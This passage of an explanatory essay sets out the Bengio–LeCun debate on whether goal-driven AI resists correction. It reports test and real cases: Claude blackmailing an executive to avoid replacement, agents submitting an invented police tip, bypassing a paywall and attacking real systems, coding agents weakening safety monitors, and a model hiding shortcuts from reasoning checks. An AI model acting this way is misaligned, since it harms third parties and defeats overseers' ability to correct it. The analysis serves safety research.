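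But Bengio's argument applies even to an AI that understands what we want. He wrote in his FAQ that "this doesn't mean that it will do what we want". A commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* thought the two had missed a chance to make this reply to Mitchell on stage. Similarly, a biologist who knows exactly why sugar tastes good may still want cake. Bengio's essay describes pleasure as evolution's proxy for survival and reproduction, and addiction as satisfying that proxy while defeating its purpose.

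Mitchell's objection does make part of the problem easier. If a machine understands what people mean, designers don't have to spell it all out, and can try to make acting on that understanding its goal. But they would have to do this through training, which rewards behaviour that looks good to the people judging it. A machine that understands those people perfectly is also best placed to flatter them, as an employee who understood the manager perfectly would be. Bengio says that reinforcement learning makes LLMs try to please their human raters, not necessarily tell them the truth.

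### Can people correct the goals as they go?

LeCun answers that engineers will fix bad goals as they find them, as he said Facebook did with its rankings. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer some support for this. In their model, ruin is no longer inevitable when the person can replace the machine's goal at regular intervals. If each new goal covers the features that matter most to the person at that point, every round can leave the person better off.

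The same approach works in the 10-hour example. A manager who rewards output for the first five hours and care for the next five gets the full 25, even from the pure maximiser.

The guarantee has three conditions. The machine must not waste resources, or the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. It must change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not prevent them from changing its goal. Bengio's worries about wrong goals and self-preservation both concern this last condition. At the fifth hour, the maximiser's expected further output is five units if its goal stays the same and zero if the manager changes it. Its current goal therefore favours blocking the change whenever doing so would reduce output by less than five units.

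Bengio also doubts that people would get enough chances to make corrections. He points out that societies keep patching their laws as companies find loopholes, and says it is unclear whether they could do this many times against a machine smarter than the best legal team. LeCun told Griffiths that if developers realise things are going wrong, "we just stop". Bengio answers in his FAQ that people can be greedy or malicious, or can fail to see the danger. His example is the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which went ahead despite uncertainty about whether a chain reaction could ignite the atmosphere. It did not, but if it had, nobody could have corrected the mistake.

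## What have AI agents done since, and what do the two men conclude?

In 2023 LeCun asked people to imagine a staff of machines, and AI companies now have one. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, estimates that in October its agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, which is as many hours as nearly six full-time assistants would work. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically trade 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the agents.

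AI agents are not yet smarter than their managers at everything. OpenAI's estimates of coding agents' success rates range from 79% at watching training runs for problems to 25% at writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Researchers complained about the agents' judgement and may also have changed which tasks they hand over, which could explain some of the improvement since March. In its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. But the agents are capable and work for human managers, so their behaviour is some evidence about LeCun's forecast.

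### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In the best-known test of self-preservation, in 2025, Anthropic put its AI model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company and let it read internal emails. The emails suggested that the company would soon shut the model down and revealed that an executive was having an affair. In one run, The Jerusalem Post reported, Claude threatened to expose the affair. It resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, and other developers' models behaved similarly.

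In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) varied the scenario to see what led models to attempt blackmail. No model tried it when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between the model's goal and the company's. When the company planned to replace the model with one that had the same goal, most models still tried blackmail, though many did so less often.

That last result fits Bengio's argument only partly. A machine that wants to survive only so that it can reach its goal has little reason to fight a successor that will pursue the same goal. His argument therefore predicts the fall in the rates, but it doesn't explain the blackmail that remained. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to internet text "that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic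 says*. On this account, Claude was imitating the AIs it had read about, though the executive would still be blackmailed.

The obvious criticism is that the scene was contrived. It gave the model a secret, a deadline and hardly any other way to stay in operation, and a system trained on a great deal of fiction might well act out the story. To check whether Claude was playing along, Lynch and colleagues had it first judge whether the situation was real. It tried blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it called the situation real and 6.5% of the runs where it called it a test. This weakens the criticism, although what a model writes about its beliefs is not a reliable guide to them. The experiment didn't measure how often a situation like this would arise at work, and Lynch and colleagues knew of no case of such behavior outside a test.

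### Getting round restrictions

There is now evidence of goal misspecification from real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on someone else's server, submitted a sensitive form, or reached data that required a token or a fee. Most were what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

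*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude filled in a police department's form with an invented tip. In another case, while helping with an internal statistics project, Claude obtained vote counts that the state of Georgia normally charges for. In a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026), Anthropic said nobody had asked Claude to do this.

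Claude didn't need a drive to dominate or an interest in its own survival to do these things. It resembles the robot that breaks the vase while carrying boxes because its contract covers only boxes. The main difference is that Claude could probably have explained why a statistician shouldn't do what it did. Bengio had said that a machine may understand what people want and still not do it.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred, as Rijo points out, so nobody outside the company can work out a rate. A rate is available for one test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting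 incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. But this was a hacking exercise run without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models, so the rate is weak evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary office work.

The best defence of the models here is that their instructions were ambiguous, so they could do damage without working against their operators. After similar incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic at first blamed human error. It argued that the models had reasonably mistaken real systems for simulated ones, and that a prompt stating which systems were off limits might have prevented all the incidents, The Decoder reported. One model worked out for itself that it was attacking an unrelated system, and stopped.

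Anthropic then tested this defence by changing a transcript so that it gave plainer signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 attacked anyway, while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely. Anthropic called the conduct misaligned, but added that the models had never strayed from the exercise or tried to hide evidence, and had sometimes tried to stop.

So ambiguous instructions explain some of the incidents but not all. They are also a normal part of delegation, and a manager who understands less than the staff will often have to give them. Anthropic said in October that clearer wording might have prevented some of the failures on real websites, but that people give AI ambiguous tasks every day.

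Two further cases involve OpenAI. According to EconoTimes, the company reported on 20 October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The next month California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, the state alleges, agents escaped their testing environments. Neither case is evidence of self-preservation unless someone establishes why the agents acted as they did.

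### Evidence that training can work

In October 2026 Google described tests designed to tempt its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, into sabotaging safety monitoring. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model did not do so, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. LeCun would expect this kind of result from competent engineers. The result is weaker evidence if the model recognized that it was being tested, since Claude behaved far better in the blackmail test when it said it was being tested.

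Dragan and Popa also describe a training accident in which Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but also penalised what it wrote in its reasoning. This partly rewarded the model for not mentioning shortcuts. Shortcuts that it discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. As LeCun would point out, the engineers did find the mistake. They found it by looking for shortcuts that the model hadn't mentioned, which would be harder with a model whose work they couldn't follow.

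Kutasov and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Giving advice is different from facing a dilemma yourself, so what the models learned carried over to a new kind of situation. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, which is consistent with stories about bad AIs having caused some of the misbehaviour. When the researchers trained the models directly on cases like those in the test, test scores improved but results on separate audits did not.

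Anthropic says its newer models no longer attempt blackmail in the original scenario. This is progress, but the test is now widely known. Later case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog still describe agents that altered records, hid a code change or acted against a user's instructions in order to protect another model.

### Do these results apply to LeCun's design?

All these systems are LLMs, whereas LeCun's objective-driven AI would check each plan against its guardrails before acting. So his proposal is neither refuted by Claude's misconduct nor supported by Argon's good conduct.

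LeCun can even cite the blackmail results as evidence for his view that LLMs are unsafe because they imitate the people who wrote their training text. Anthropic's explanation of the results is very similar. The workarounds on real websites fit his view less well, because there the agents pursued their task too single-mindedly, which would be strange if they had no objective. This doesn't prove that they have an inner goal, but training them to complete tasks seems to have given them something that works like one.

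The record bears more directly on LeCun's prediction in the debate that people would not build unsafe machines. Companies have since built LLM agents, which he calls intrinsically unsafe, and now use them for a large share of their work. At Meta, his former employer, for example, Mark Zuckerberg backed LeCun's world-model project, but the AI organisation turned to catching up on LLMs in 2025, as LeCun recalls in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. He expects the industry to recognise the shift to his approach by early 2027, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's summary of an interview. If he is right, companies will have switched because his design works better, rather than because it is safer.

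### The exchange of February 2026

Bengio and LeCun returned to the subject of goals around the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. The blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* reproduces a Facebook post in which LeCun summarises Bengio's talk. According to LeCun, Bengio recommended AI systems that make predictions without having any goal, modelled on an idealised human scientist. He argued that goals could give a system drives and desires that bias it in dangerous ways.

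LeCun disagreed with "the whole premise", writing that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that LLMs are intrinsically unsafe, but said this was because they have no objectives and merely emulate people. In direct opposition to Bengio, he recommended that designers build AI systems so that "they can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", within guardrails.

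Part of this dispute is about the word "objective". A system that predicts has an objective in the sense that its training rewards accurate predictions, and LeCun's claim is true of Scientist AI only in this sense. Bengio objects to goals about the state of the world, such as finishing a project or winning a customer, because staying switched on helps a system achieve them. A system can be useful without such goals, just as a weather model can make useful forecasts without preferring sunshine.

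LeCun's recommendation is also vulnerable to goal misspecification. If a machine can only pursue the goal it is given, and that goal is wrong, it has no other goal that might hold it back. Preventing harm then depends entirely on the guardrails and on people's ability to change the goal.

### What happens when someone acts on the predictions?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes Bengio's alternative, called Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, with a system that answers questions using those theories. Both account for uncertainty, so when several theories fit the data, the answer reflects all of them rather than just one. Bengio told Fortune in January 2026 that he was "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. He said that three years earlier he had no idea how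 to fix the problem.

Unlike LeCun's proposed AI, Bengio's has no goal and does not search for the best plan, but anyone who uses its predictions to choose a plan adds both back.

Suppose a manager asks Scientist AI about three ways to run a project, and it answers honestly:

| Plan | Chance of finishing | Chance that people could still stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report problems as they arise | 80% | 99% |
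| Report only good news | 90% | 40% |
| Disable the off switch | 95% | 0% |

If she asks only whether a plan will finish the task, she will choose one that disables the off switch. The predictor has no wish to survive, but her question favours plans that nobody can interrupt, as the goal did in the earlier shutdown example. If she writes a short program that sends the question to the predictor and carries out the highest-scoring plan, she has built an agent with a misspecified goal.

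She is still better off with the predictor than with an agent trying to complete the project, because she can ask the second question and the predictor has no goal that would bias its answer. The agent might tell her that everything was under control because that would help it finish. Scientist AI would therefore remove one of Bengio's two problems from the predictor itself and make the other easier to notice. She would still have to think of the second question herself, and a malicious user could still choose the worst plan on purpose.

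Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other companies' agents or one's own. The agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the chance of harm, and the action goes ahead only if that chance is low enough. This is close to LeCun's guardrails, except that the checker has no goal of completing the task.

The threshold for each action has to be very low if agents take many actions. If the threshold is 0.1% and an agent takes 1,000 actions that each carry exactly that risk, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the risks are independent. Keeping the total risk to 1% would require a threshold of about 0.001% per action. Few predictors could reliably tell such small risks apart, and a cautious one would block many harmless actions, like the kitchen robot that stands still with its knife. An agent that searches for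 plans the checker will approve would also tend to find the checker's mistakes, which is Byrnes's objection to LeCun's guardrails.

### The employee as a risk

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has used the employee comparison to argue for caution. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, he argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He also argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task.

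Companies already treat their human staff this way. A bank may trust its cashiers and still count the money, because it can't tell in advance which one will be dishonest. LeCun's comparison draws on working with gifted colleagues, while Nadella's draws on the experience of security departments. Nadella's advice makes sense whether a model misbehaves because of a wrong goal, self-preservation or a story in its training data.

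It does require somebody to notice the problem in time. Anthropic began reviewing past transcripts in July and found most of its October cases that way, after Claude had already sent the form and collected the data.
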